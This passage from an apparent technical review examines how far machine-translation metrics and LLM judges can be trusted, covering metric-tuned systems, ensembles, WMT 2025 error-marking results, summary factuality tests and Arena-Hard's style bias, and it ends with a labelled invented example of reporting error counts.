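The researchers then compared the metrics sentence by sentence. When COMET had chosen the translation, the two metrics usually agreed on whether a sentence had improved, but in about a third of sentences COMET's assessment was more favourable than chrF's. Where chrF was unchanged, COMET rose by nearly 2 points on average. Human ratings from the 2024 competition showed the same kind of distortion for Tower's translations into Chinese.

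### Grading with a second metric

An obvious precaution is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. It works only as far as the two metrics make different mistakes. Let q be a translation's true quality, s an error that both metrics share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors that each makes alone:

first metric = q + s + e₁

second metric = q + s + e₂

Suppose all four are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with equal variance. If the system picks the candidate with the highest score on the first metric, q, s and e₁ rise by the same amount on average. A gain of 3 points on the first metric therefore includes 1 point of real improvement. The second metric rises by 2 points because it also contains s, so it is less misleading than the first but still shows double the real gain.

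Trained metrics often share training data and use the same type of base model, so s may be large. For instance, COMET and BLEURT scores for single sentences had a correlation of 0.75. Using BLEURT to choose Tower's translations also distorted COMET's scores, though less than using COMET did.

Pombal and colleagues also checked whether other metrics would have ranked Tower more accurately in the 2024 competition. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for comparisons between Tower and other systems, averaged over the 11 language pairs. The last column covers only comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

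| Metric | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, which chose Tower's translations | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Switching to another trained metric would not have improved the ranking, and switching to chrF, which is much less like COMET, would have made it far worse. COMET's good result here is partly luck, because Tower was better than most of its competitors and a metric that always put it first would be right most of the time.

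The same team proposes a correction called MintAdjust. It learns to predict COMET scores from those of other metrics, using translations that weren't selected using COMET, and then replaces Tower's COMET scores with its predictions. Accuracy against the strong systems rose only slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685, and accuracy against all systems stayed at 0.828. The evaluator also has to know which metric needs correcting.

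A new test set doesn't solve the problem either. Cohere tested the model in *North Small Translate* on WMT's 2026 texts, which came out after the model was finished, so the model couldn't have seen them. But a system tuned to a metric will produce the kind of translation that metric scores highly, whatever the text.

*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions. It uses CometKiwi only to choose translations and evaluates the results with five other metrics, including BLEU, MetricX and XCOMET. XCOMET belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, so a high XCOMET score is weaker evidence than a high score from an unrelated metric. For English to Japanese, the paper also collects human ratings, which can reveal errors that all the metrics miss.

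## Would a better or combined metric remove the problem?

Some newer metrics catch far more wrong names and numbers than older ones did, so a good enough metric might seem to make a single score safe. If a metric always agreed with a panel of experts, developers could get the panel's verdict in minutes. Most would rarely regret following it, since reasonable changes to the weighting mostly reorder systems with similar scores. Researchers are trying to get closer to such a metric by combining existing ones, training metrics to mark individual errors, and having metrics compare two translations directly.

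### Combining metrics

An average of several metrics is more reliable than one metric if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of n metrics has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the metrics' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging three metrics cuts the error variance to a third of a single metric's. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, averaging three cuts it only to 73 per cent, and adding more metrics can't bring it below 60 per cent. Trained metrics tend to share mistakes, so their ρ may well be high.

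A developer can also use regression to learn how much each metric should count. The regression looks for the formula that best predicts each translation's human score from its scores on several metrics. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues, 2025) describes ensembles of this kind by Charles University in Prague and the translation software company Phrase.

Their smaller joint ensemble has three very different members. One is a trained metric that predicts a score directly, much as CometKiwi does. Another, AutoLQA, is a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini that lists the errors in a translation, and a formula turns the list into a score. The third, mr6, prompts the open model Gemma 3 to rate seven qualities, such as terminology and fluency, in separate requests. A final prompt requests an overall score based only on those seven ratings.

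On two sets of development data, this ensemble had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with human scores of 0.294 and 0.356, compared with 0.279 and 0.315 for AutoLQA, its best member on both sets. Most of the gain came from combining AutoLQA with the trained metric, since adding mr6 raised the correlation by only 0.001 and 0.008. A larger ensemble of all 23 of the teams' scores did no better than the one with three. Hrabal and colleagues picked the regression method by its results on these same data, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The ensemble did worse than AutoLQA on Japanese to Chinese (0.196 against 0.246).

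The results were more mixed in WMT's 2025 comparison. The table shows the averages that Lavie and colleagues report for the 14 language pairs with references.

| Entry | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLQA | 0.707 | 0.398 |
| mr6 | 0.738 | 0.458 |
| Ensemble of three scores | 0.609 | 0.487 |
| Ensemble of 23 scores | 0.612 | 0.485 |

Both ensembles were better than AutoLQA and mr6 at judging single passages but much worse at ranking systems. The teams didn't enter the trained metric separately, so these results don't show whether the ensembles beat their best member.

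The gain on single passages may come from the trained metric breaking ties, since AutoLQA counts errors and often gives two translations the same score. The loss at the system level may come from learning the formula on other languages, since the human scores used for training cover seven language pairs, only three of which were among the 14 in the test. Systems tuned to metrics explain only part of the loss. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, the ensemble of three rose to 0.671, still below AutoLQA's 0.743 and mr6's 0.740.

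### Weights that depend on the source sentence

If metrics have different strengths, a fixed formula for combining them may be too crude. In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) let the formula depend on the source sentence. They grouped source sentences into six clusters by the similarity of their embeddings and learned a separate formula for each cluster. They trained the formulas on WMT data from 2021 to 2024 for English into Czech, Chinese, Ukrainian and Japanese, and tested them on the 2025 data.

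In some clusters, the metric that counted most was a plausible choice: BLEU for very short texts from online shops and social media, a version of MetricX-24 for news, and COMET for long literary passages. But the separate formulas didn't improve the results of the best method, a small neural network. The table shows versions trained on all four language pairs together, beside the best single member at each level. GEMBA here runs on Qwen3-30B, an open model.

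| Metric | Segment level | System level |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.562 | 0.633 |
| GEMBA | 0.352 | 0.768 |
| Linear formula | 0.481 | 0.373 |
| Neural network, one for all sentences | 0.576 | 0.787 |
| Neural network, one per cluster | 0.573 | 0.782 |

The single network beat COMET-22 by 0.014 on single passages and GEMBA by 0.019 on whole systems. It is more useful than these small gains suggest, because it does well at both levels, while COMET-22 and GEMBA each do well at only one. An evaluator who needs both kinds of judgement would have good reason to use it.

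Combining metrics can give worse results than using one alone. The linear formula, which multiplies each metric's score by a fixed weight and adds the results, ranked systems far less accurately than either COMET-22 or GEMBA. Zhang and colleagues warn that a learned formula can pick up quirks of its component metrics, such as a reward for literal overlap, that happen to predict human scores in the training data. Even the network did slightly worse than COMET-22 at both levels on English to Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used alone as a judge, ranked systems better than any of the combinations, scoring about 0.85.

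### Metrics that mark errors

A metric can also report individual errors. XCOMET marks the words it classifies as wrong and rates the severity of each error, and an LLM judge can do the same if prompted to. Users can convert such a list into a score with any weights they choose, but not the reverse. In 2026, WMT uses this kind of conversion to automatically enter every submission to its error-marking task in its tasks on predicting scores and finding error-free passages as well.

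WMT tests such a metric by comparing the characters the metric marks as errors with those a human annotator marked. Precision is the share of the metric's marked characters that the annotator also marked, recall is the share of the annotator's marked characters that the metric also marked, and F1 combines the two. A character marked with the wrong severity gets half credit.

Even a test of error marking gives some errors more weight than others. In "I don't speak Spanish!", suppose the annotator marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, nine characters in all. A metric that marks "Spanish!" as one major error gets full credit for seven characters and half credit for the exclamation mark. Its precision is 7.5/8, its recall is 7.5/9, and its F1 is 88 per cent. A metric that correctly marks only "I" has an F1 of 20 per cent. Each metric marked one of the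 two major errors, and MQM would deduct 5 points for either, but counting characters gives "Spanish" seven times the weight of "I".

SPAN-ACES, an extension of ACES that records where each error is, was an early test of this ability. The guesses drawn from COMET-22's internal links, described earlier, had an F1 of 26.9 out of 100. Moghe and colleagues concluded that metrics that mark errors needed considerable improvement, but still recommended that developers focus on error labels instead of scores.

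### The 2025 error-marking task

WMT's 2025 task used translations by real systems, which may contain many errors or none. Three teams entered. One submitted GemSpanEval, a version of Gemma 3 trained on WMT's earlier MQM annotations. The AIP team told OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to tag errors, marking as little as possible and only when confident. Phrase entered AutoLQA, and the organisers added XCOMET for comparison.

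A second person had annotated the same translations for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The next table gives the average F1 over those pairs. The pooled figure counts all the characters in a language pair together, while the per-passage figure gives every passage equal weight.

| Annotator | F1, pooled (%) | F1, per passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GemSpanEval | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 11.9 | 16.0 |
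| AIP | 11.7 | 30.9 |
| AutoLQA | 8.6 | 15.9 |
| Second human | 40.0 | 67.5 |

The official averages for the second human are higher, at 47.5 and 71.6, but they seem wrong. The individual language results give those averages only if the two pairs without a second annotator count as 100 per cent. Even after this correction, the second human scores well above the metrics. Over all 16 pairs, the best metric scores were 13.5 pooled (GemSpanEval) and 30.3 per passage (AIP).

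GemSpanEval ranks first in one column and last in the other. Lavie and colleagues suggest that passages in the wrong dialect are partly responsible. Annotators often marked these passages in full, which adds many characters to the pooled count. In Egyptian Arabic, AIP had a pooled F1 of 4.6, against 20.6 for GemSpanEval. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) warns that weighting every passage equally can also mislead, by making metrics that miss many errors look better than they are. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* finds that seemingly similar ways of calculating precision, recall and F1 can rank metrics very differently.

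The results also depend heavily on the language. The next table gives the pooled F1 of the best metric and of the second human for translations from English into seven languages.

| Language | Best metric (%) | Second human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 35.4 (GemSpanEval) | 93.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 20.6 (GemSpanEval) | 78.0 |
| Serbian | 22.5 (XCOMET-XXL) | 60.0 |
| Icelandic | 28.7 (XCOMET-XXL) | 38.2 |
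| Ukrainian | 9.0 (AIP) | 36.9 |
| Chinese | 8.9 (AIP) | 12.3 |
| Japanese | 10.1 (AIP) | 12.0 |

In Maasai, the annotators agreed closely partly because they often found the same translations worthless and marked whole passages as wrong. In Chinese and Japanese, the metrics do almost as well as the second annotator only because the two annotators rarely marked the same characters. A low F1 in those languages is therefore weak evidence that a metric is worse than a human annotator.

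### How far to trust the labels

A metric can identify an error correctly and still lose credit because its boundaries differ from the annotator's. If the annotator marks "Spanish" and the metric marks "speak Spanish", both spans cover the same error. Counting how many serious errors each system makes doesn't require exact boundaries, so the F1 scores probably understate how useful the labels are.

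Newer results are more encouraging for serious errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares four language models with human annotators on long web texts in 70 language pairs. Two rounds of human annotation agreed on the location of errors with an F1 of 0.36. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the humans was 0.33, and the other three models' was 0.23 to 0.28. On major errors and mistranslations, Gemini agreed with the humans significantly better than the humans agreed with each other. On minor errors, its agreement with them was only 0.19, compared with 0.27 between humans. The humans also rarely agreed on which passages contained no errors, with an F1 of 0.18.

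In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues had open language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation in a single response. The scores ranked systems better than traditional neural metrics did, but a model could give a sound overall score and still list the wrong errors.

Cost can also lead developers to leave out the error labels. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried various prompts for an LLM judge, kept those that separated good translations from bad ones well, and chose the cheapest and fastest combination of prompt and model. With their final prompt, the judge gives a score but doesn't list errors. The score may be all a company needs to decide which translations a person should check, but it doesn't let a user reweight the errors.

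WMT's 2025 correction task gives some idea of what happens when a program relies on automatic error labels. One entry deleted the words that the labels marked as wrong and had a language model fill the gaps. It came last of eight, and on average its corrections lowered the translations' scores. Phrase's team judged the labels too noisy to be useful and built its correction systems without them. But filling gaps may be a poor way to correct a translation even with perfect labels. The task also graded the corrections with a COMET metric. Hrabal and colleagues had a person compare 50 of their Czech corrections with the originals, without saying which was which. The person preferred the correction in 31 cases and the original in nine, although the official ranking had shown no improvement.

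### Comparing two translations at once

Most metrics score one translation at a time, but users usually want to know which of two is better. *PEAR* (2026) describes a metric that receives the source and both translations together and predicts the difference in quality. A positive number favours translation A, a negative one favours B, and a number near zero means that they are about equally good. The researchers trained it on the differences between human scores. They also penalised it by

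(d(A, B) + d(B, A))²

where d is the predicted difference. This term is zero only if swapping the translations reverses the sign and changes nothing else, so it discourages the metric from favouring whichever translation comes first.

To isolate the benefit of comparing, the researchers trained ordinary metrics on the same data from the same language models. The table gives the average of system-level and segment-level agreement on WMT's 2024 test, on a scale of 0 to 100. The metrics in the rows with extra data were also trained on error annotations by GPT-4.1 mini.

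| Language model and training data | One at a time | Side by side (PEAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 68.6 | 69.4 |
| Small, extra data | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Large | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Large, extra data | 69.4 | 70.1 |

Comparing the translations raised agreement by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The small metric gained at least twice as much from this as from using a language model six times the size. In a further test with more training data and a human reference in place of one translation, the best version of PEAR scored 70.8. A reference-free version of MetricX-24 with 13 billion parameters scored 71.4, and GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge, scored 71.1, but neither lead was statistically significant. PEAR's main advantage is therefore its small size, since even its large version has only 3.5 billion parameters.

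Comparing every pair of systems takes a lot of computation, because 20 systems make 190 pairs. *PEAR* shows that the metric can instead compare every system with one fixed translation of each passage, which needs only 20 comparisons per passage. The metric ranked about the same against other metrics whether a person, a good system or a very poor one produced the fixed translation.

PEAR could also be useful in an ensemble. Its predicted differences correlated at about 0.71 with those of the large MetricX-24 on English to German, but only about 0.26 on Japanese to Chinese. Both metrics agree fairly well with human raters, so they probably make some different mistakes. The researchers haven't yet found out which kinds of error cause the divergence.

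### Missed errors and chosen weights

All three approaches can reduce the number of errors a metric misses or misjudges, but none can determine what weights a user should give to different errors. An ensemble learns to predict human totals, and PEAR learns to predict differences between human totals, so both adopt the weights behind those totals. In the earlier example, system P has 10 major and 10 minor errors, and system Q has 6 major and 35 minor ones. A perfect PEAR trained on the usual MQM penalties would rate P 5 points better than Q, but a user who counts a major error as ten minor ones would prefer Q.

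Error labels let users apply their own weights only if the metric detects different kinds of error about equally well. Suppose it detects every major error but only 40 per cent of the minor ones. It then reports 10 major and 4 minor errors for P, and 6 major and 14 minor errors for Q.

| Cost of a major error, in minor errors | True totals (P, Q) | Reported totals (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30, 47 | 24, 26 |
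| 5 | 60, 65 | 54, 44 |
| 10 | 110, 95 | 104, 74 |

A user who counts a major error as five minor ones should choose P, but the reported totals favour Q. Missing 60 per cent of the minor errors has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the weight of a major error by 2.5, so this user gets the ranking for a ratio of 12.5 instead of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have this kind of bias, since it agreed with people much better on major errors than on minor ones.

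An evaluator could correct for the errors a metric misses by having people annotate a sample, estimating what share of each kind of error the metric finds, and scaling up its counts. This works only if the metric finds the same share in both systems being compared. If one system was tuned to the metric, the shares probably differ, because tuning mainly removes errors that the metric detects.

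## Does the problem also arise for summaries, chat answers and other open-ended text?

A summary, like a translation, has a source text that a reader can check its statements against. Researchers have therefore tested summary metrics much as they test translation metrics, one kind of error at a time. Many chat questions have no source text, and evaluators of the answers mostly rely on LLM judges or readers' preferences.

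### Factual errors in summaries

The main early test is *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, in which Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sorted the factual errors in 2,250 machine-written news summaries into seven types. Three crowd workers checked every sentence. The types form three groups:

- errors within a statement, such as "rejected" where the article has "approved", or a wrong name or date
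- errors between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, or events in the wrong order
- statements that a reader can't check against the article, because they add new information or are too ungrammatical to understand

To see which errors a metric detects, the researchers left out one group of errors at a time and measured how far the metric's correlation with the human judgements fell. A large fall means the metric was detecting those errors. They used partial correlations to control for differences between systems and between the two collections of articles. Otherwise a metric could correlate well with the judgements just because its scores depended on which system wrote the summary.

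The table shows five of the metrics. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary, while BERTScore here compares the summary with the article. FactCC and DAE are trained to detect whether the article supports the summary, and QAGS checks whether a set of questions has the same answers in the article and the summary.

| Metric | Overall correlation | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
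| BERTScore (precision) | 0.27 | Uncheckable statements | Errors within a statement |
| FactCC | 0.20 | Errors within a statement (best of all) | Errors between statements |
| DAE | 0.16 | Errors between statements (best of all) | – |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | Uncheckable statements | Errors within a statement |
| QAGS | 0.06 | Errors within a statement | Errors between statements |

The metric with the highest overall correlation was therefore a poor choice for catching wrong verbs and names. The correlations also depended on which collection of articles was summarized. On summaries of about three sentences, FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 and BERTScore 0.35. On one-sentence summaries, which often contained information missing from the article, FactCC had 0.07 and BERTScore 0.18. So for summaries, as for translation, there is direct evidence that metrics miss different errors and that the mix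 of errors in the test affects which metric ranks highest.

All these correlations are low, and the summarization systems date from 2019 or earlier. They made far more mistakes than current systems do, and 60 per cent of the summaries had at least one factual error.

### LLM judges and summaries

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) tested four LLM judges by error type in *DIAL-SUMMER*. They had a language model summarize 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and expert annotators marked the errors. The judges then looked for one type of error at a time. The table gives balanced accuracy for the two strongest judges. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of summaries with the error that the judge flags and the share of summaries without it that the judge passes. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

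| Error | GPT-5 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the conversation left out | 82.9 | 60.3 |
| Turns in the wrong order | 78.4 | 73.4 |
| A speaker's claim presented as fact | 78.0 | 56.8 |
| Added explanation | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Wrong speaker | 70.8 | 72.9 |
| Details wrongly linked | 68.8 | 54.1 |
| Invented remark | 62.8 | 64.7 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 |
| Any hallucination | 67.2 | 68.4 |

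The last row comes from a separate test in which the judges looked for all kinds of false content at once. Claude is slightly ahead on that test, but GPT-5 is 15 points better at noticing wrongly linked details and more than 20 points better on omissions and on claims presented as fact. This study doesn't count those last two as hallucination. A company that chose its judge by the last row could easily pick the wrong one for checking customer calls, where leaving out a complaint may be the worst error.

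Both judges performed close to chance on changed meaning, a broad category that ranges from "tofu" for "mushroom" to a slight exaggeration. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerate more change than the annotators did. Most error types each appear in only 15 to 30 per cent of the summaries, or roughly 30 to 60 examples, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) reused the FRANK error types in *InFi-Check*. They had language models write short texts based on news and encyclopedia articles, then insert one error of a chosen type. The judge had to name the type, or recognize that the text had no error. The researchers trained their own model, InFi-Checker, on errors made in the same way.

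| Error type | Items | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 (%) | InFi-Checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb or relation | 85 | 80 | 64 | 95 |
| Wrong name or thing | 21 | 76 | 57 | 90 |
| Wrong time, place or manner | 29 | 45 | 62 | 79 |
| Wrong pronoun or reference | 64 | 50 | 42 | 95 |
| Wrong link between statements | 30 | 3 | 17 | 87 |
| Not in the article | 38 | 84 | 61 | 100 |
| No error | 252 | 85 | 41 | 89 |

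GPT-4o correctly named the error type for only one of the 30 wrong links, and GPT-5 for five. This looks like the weakness that FactCC and QAGS had in 2021, and *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) also found that three metrics generally did worst on errors between statements. But this test gives no credit to a judge that notices a wrong link and labels it as another type of error. GPT-5 did well in the test by Ramnath and colleagues, which only asked judges whether the turns were in the wrong order. So it isn't clear that current judges often overlook these errors in real summaries.

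Artificial errors also probably make InFi-Checker look better than it is. Its huge lead over GPT-5 on those errors almost disappeared on the real errors in FRANK, where a version of InFi-Checker had a balanced accuracy of 77.2 per cent and GPT-5 had 76.5. For FRANK, the researchers counted only whether a model recognized that there was an error.

### One overall verdict on a chat answer

Arena-Hard is a popular benchmark of 500 difficult questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, and a model's score is essentially how often it wins. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge's original instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity, errors and missing information. The judge must combine all of these into one verdict, so it also determines how much each one counts.

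In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues looked for these hidden weights. They asked the judge for an overall preference and for separate preferences on five criteria, then compared the scores across models. Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

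These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdict. Better models tend to be better at most things, and a judge that has already picked a winner may also give it high marks for style. A second experiment is more informative because it changed one quality at a time in all of one model's answers and measured how far the model's overall score fell.

| Change to each answer | Fall in overall score (%) |
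|---|---|
| Plain, repetitive wording | 8 |
| One important fact made false | 13 |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63 |
| Irritating, sarcastic tone | 96 |

A false fact lowered the judge's score far less than a sarcastic tone did, much as a wrong number lowered BERTScore less than lower-case letters did. The comparison is somewhat unequal, because sarcasm affects the whole answer and the false fact may affect only one sentence. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also a small model from 2024 and may have missed some false facts that a stronger judge would presumably detect.

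The overall verdict also ranks models differently from tests with known right answers. Across eight strong models, scores on two such tests, LiveBench and HELM, had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Arena-Hard's correlations with them were only 0.51 and 0.40. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, had slightly higher correlations of 0.65 and 0.68, so human preferences differ from tests of knowledge too. With only eight models, one unusual model can change these figures a lot. Arena-Hard has also changed since then. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the official configuration of version 2.0 uses a different judge and "style control", which corrects for features such as length and formatting.

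### Does scoring each criterion separately help?

If a judge's general impression influences its score on every criterion, separate scores are less informative than they seem. Psychologists call this influence a halo effect. In its main tests, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tries to reduce the effect by giving the judge one criterion at a time.

Human raters have the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this halo effect as the extent to which a rater's scores for different traits of an essay still move together after statistical adjustment for the essay's quality. On one set of essays, the median for the LLM judges was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the median for the judges was 0.37, and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. On both sets, no judge had a stronger halo than the more affected human. According to the study, these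 values depend heavily on the calibration and the scoring scheme, but they don't suggest that an LLM judge's separate scores are more affected than a person's.

A tester can also check whether the overall verdict follows from the separate ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) fits a formula that predicts a judge's overall verdict from its verdicts on each criterion, and calculates

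unexplained part = √(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in the overall verdicts that the formula explains. The result is 0 if the criteria fully account for the verdict and 1 if they explain nothing. A low value doesn't mean that the weights are sensible, since a judge that looked only at style would also get 0.

A more basic fault of overall scores is that they vary when nothing has changed. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models score each answer ten times. At least a fifth of the scores differed from the model's most frequent score for that answer. Most scores were also near the top of the scale, so good and bad answers often tied.

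Asking more questions can't remove all of the unreliability. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that, with a single judge, the reliability of a ranking approaches

σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

as the number of questions grows. Here σₛ² is the variance between systems, and σₛⱼ² is the variance that arises because judges favour different systems. If the two are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.5 however many questions there are. But the scoring method can make a large difference. On the same questions, a generic overall rubric needed 18 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, while the benchmark's own scoring method needed three. Systems of similar quality remain hard to rank. Among ten current leading models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variation in scores on three of four question sets.

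### Separate human ratings

Human ratings on several criteria show more directly whether rankings differ. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for a WMT task on following instructions in many languages, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*. In one part, 17 models summarized product and restaurant reviews, usually in a different language from the reviews. People rated 18 summaries by each model in each language on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives preliminary averages over 12 languages. The overall average also includes coherence.

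| Model | Overall | Naturalness | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.05 | 5.84 | 6.03 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.99 | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.95 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.72 | 5.36 | 5.80 | 5.93 |
| Command A | 5.66 | 5.29 | 5.75 | 5.87 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.63 | 5.59 | 5.61 | 5.53 |

Command A and Aya Expanse have almost the same overall score, but Aya ranks fourth of the 17 for naturalness and Command A ranks tenth, while for coverage Command A ranks sixth and Aya eleventh. Aya is therefore the better choice for someone who wants readable summaries, and Command A for someone who wants no complaint left out.

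In the published averages, naturalness and faithfulness rank 13 of the 55 pairs among the 11 best summarizers in opposite orders (24 per cent), and naturalness and coverage do so for 17 (31 per cent). In translation, accuracy and fluency ranked 26 to 33 per cent of system pairs in opposite orders. Including the six weakest summarizers lowers the shares to 10 and 15 per cent, because weak models tend to be worse at everything. Many of the gaps between the best models are only a few hundredths of a point, so rating errors probably account for some of the reversals.

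The results were similar for open-ended requests, such as writing a news article about a new shopping centre. Claude 4 ranked third of 16 models for naturalness and ninth for following instructions, although the leading models' scores were again close.

Kocmi and colleagues also had language models judge the same outputs by the same criteria. On the open-ended requests, the best judges, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, put 95 per cent of model pairs in the same order as people did. They ordered about six of the 120 pairs differently, which could still affect the top places because the ten best models were within 0.26 points of one another.

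On single answers, no judge averaged above 0.57 accuracy for open-ended requests or 0.51 for summaries. Random guessing would be right only a third of the time, because the possible verdicts are better, worse or equal. But GPT-4.1 gave nearly perfect marks to almost all the summaries from several models. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that judges may rank summarizers correctly by responding to irrelevant features of the text. When judging translations, GPT-4.1 also did much better on whole systems than on single passages.

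### From one setting to another

If a metric is reliable for news summaries, it might not be for meeting notes. Deviyani and Diaz (2025) propose a way to check this in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*. The tester takes outputs from one setting, such as a particular system, and damages each of them, for example by deleting a word. The metric's local accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the original above the damaged version:

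local accuracy = (1 / |X|) × Σₓ (1 / |Qₓ|) × Σ 1[ m(x, y) > m(x, y′) ]

X is the set of inputs in that setting, and Qₓ contains pairs for the input x, each made up of an original output y and a damaged version y′. In the researchers' invented example, one metric has a local accuracy of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in three settings, and another has 0.7 in all three. Both average 0.7, but the first is a bad choice for the third setting.

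For translation, the order of the metrics changed with the system that produced the text. It also changed for recommender systems, which produce ranked lists of items. For speech recognition, each metric's accuracy varied from speaker to speaker, but the order of the metrics stayed nearly the same. Deviyani and Diaz suggest this is because a recording usually has only one right transcript, and the usual metrics all compare the output with it in similar ways. Summaries and chat answers have many acceptable versions, so by this reasoning they should behave more like translations, but the study didn't test them.

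Some of the variation in accuracy comes from the method itself. Deleting a word clearly worsens a good translation but may barely affect a bad one, so the metrics' local accuracy rose almost steadily with translation quality.

There is some direct evidence for summaries. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models damage reference texts to set degrees, from a harmless paraphrase to severe hallucination. They ranked metrics by how well they performed on these texts, then compared that ranking with one based on human ratings. For answers to questions in Czech, the two rankings correlated at up to 0.96. For English news summaries, the metrics' ranking depended heavily on which model did the damage, and its correlation with the human-based ranking was 0.83 with Qwen 3 but 0.04 with Llama 3.3.

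### What differs from translation

The open-ended requests in the WMT task had no source text, and the raters scored only naturalness, coherence and how well the answer followed the instructions. About a quarter of the requests asked for information, but no criterion covered whether the answers were true. A model could therefore invent facts without necessarily losing points. A rater who knows both languages can check a translation against its source, but a rater of chat answers may have to research the subject.

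Researchers also disagree more about what counts as an error. FRANK has seven error types and *DIAL-SUMMER* has ten, while *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) uses four. Omissions are the hardest to define, because every summary leaves something out. Ramnath and colleagues found that 30 per cent of their summaries skipped a whole turn of the conversation, while 73 per cent left out at least one detail. An evaluator could report either figure as the omission rate, depending on the definition used.

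These studies don't show that people agree less about summaries than about translations. The FRANK annotators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was factual, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa for the type of error was only 0.39, even for sentences that all three considered wrong. Translation raters also disagree a lot, and the studies measure agreement in different ways.

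The proof that accuracy and fluency conflict applies to summaries only by analogy. The mathematics would still work if an article replaced the source sentence, but nobody has measured the tradeoff curve for summaries. For a chat question with no source or reference, an evaluator would first need to define accuracy differently.

The evidence on tuning is also indirect. Feuer and colleagues found that a small model fine-tuned to write long, polite answers beat GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, which they call "stylistic reward hacking". This resembles what happened with translation systems tuned to COMET. But they didn't train copies of one model with different judges, as Pombal and colleagues did with translation metrics, so the result doesn't show how much of the model's score came from tuning to the judge.

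## What should evaluators report instead of one winning score?

An evaluator can let readers choose their own weights by publishing the error counts behind the total. The invented report below gives these counts for two systems, Alder and Birch. Both translated the same 1,000 English passages, half into German and half into Polish. Half the passages came from news articles and half from medicine leaflets. Three metrics scored every translation, and professional translators marked the errors in a random sample of 200 passages, 50 for each combination of language and text type. The penalty is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

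| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Human sample (200 passages)** | | |
| Total points per passage | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Accuracy points per passage | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Fluency points per passage | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| Major errors: wrong numbers, doses and names | 12 | 2 |
| Major errors: other accuracy | 18 | 20 |
| Major errors: fluency | 4 | 10 |
| Minor errors: accuracy | 40 | 40 |
| Minor errors: fluency | 110 | 220 |
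| Total points per passage, German / Polish | 1.40 / 1.80 | 2.00 / 2.20 |
| Total points per passage, news / leaflets | 1.55 / 1.65 | 2.10 / 2.10 |
| Wrong numbers, doses and names, news / leaflets | 2 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
| **All 1,000 passages** | | |
| Empty, unrelated or wrong-language outputs | 3 | 4 |
| chrF | 58.1 | 57.6 |
| COMET-22 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 84 | 82 |

Alder scores better than Birch on all three metrics, and its total is better both overall and in each language and text type. But in 100 leaflet passages, Alder got ten numbers, doses or names wrong, and Birch got one wrong. A hospital that prints its leaflets unchecked should choose Birch, since a clumsy sentence does a patient little harm.

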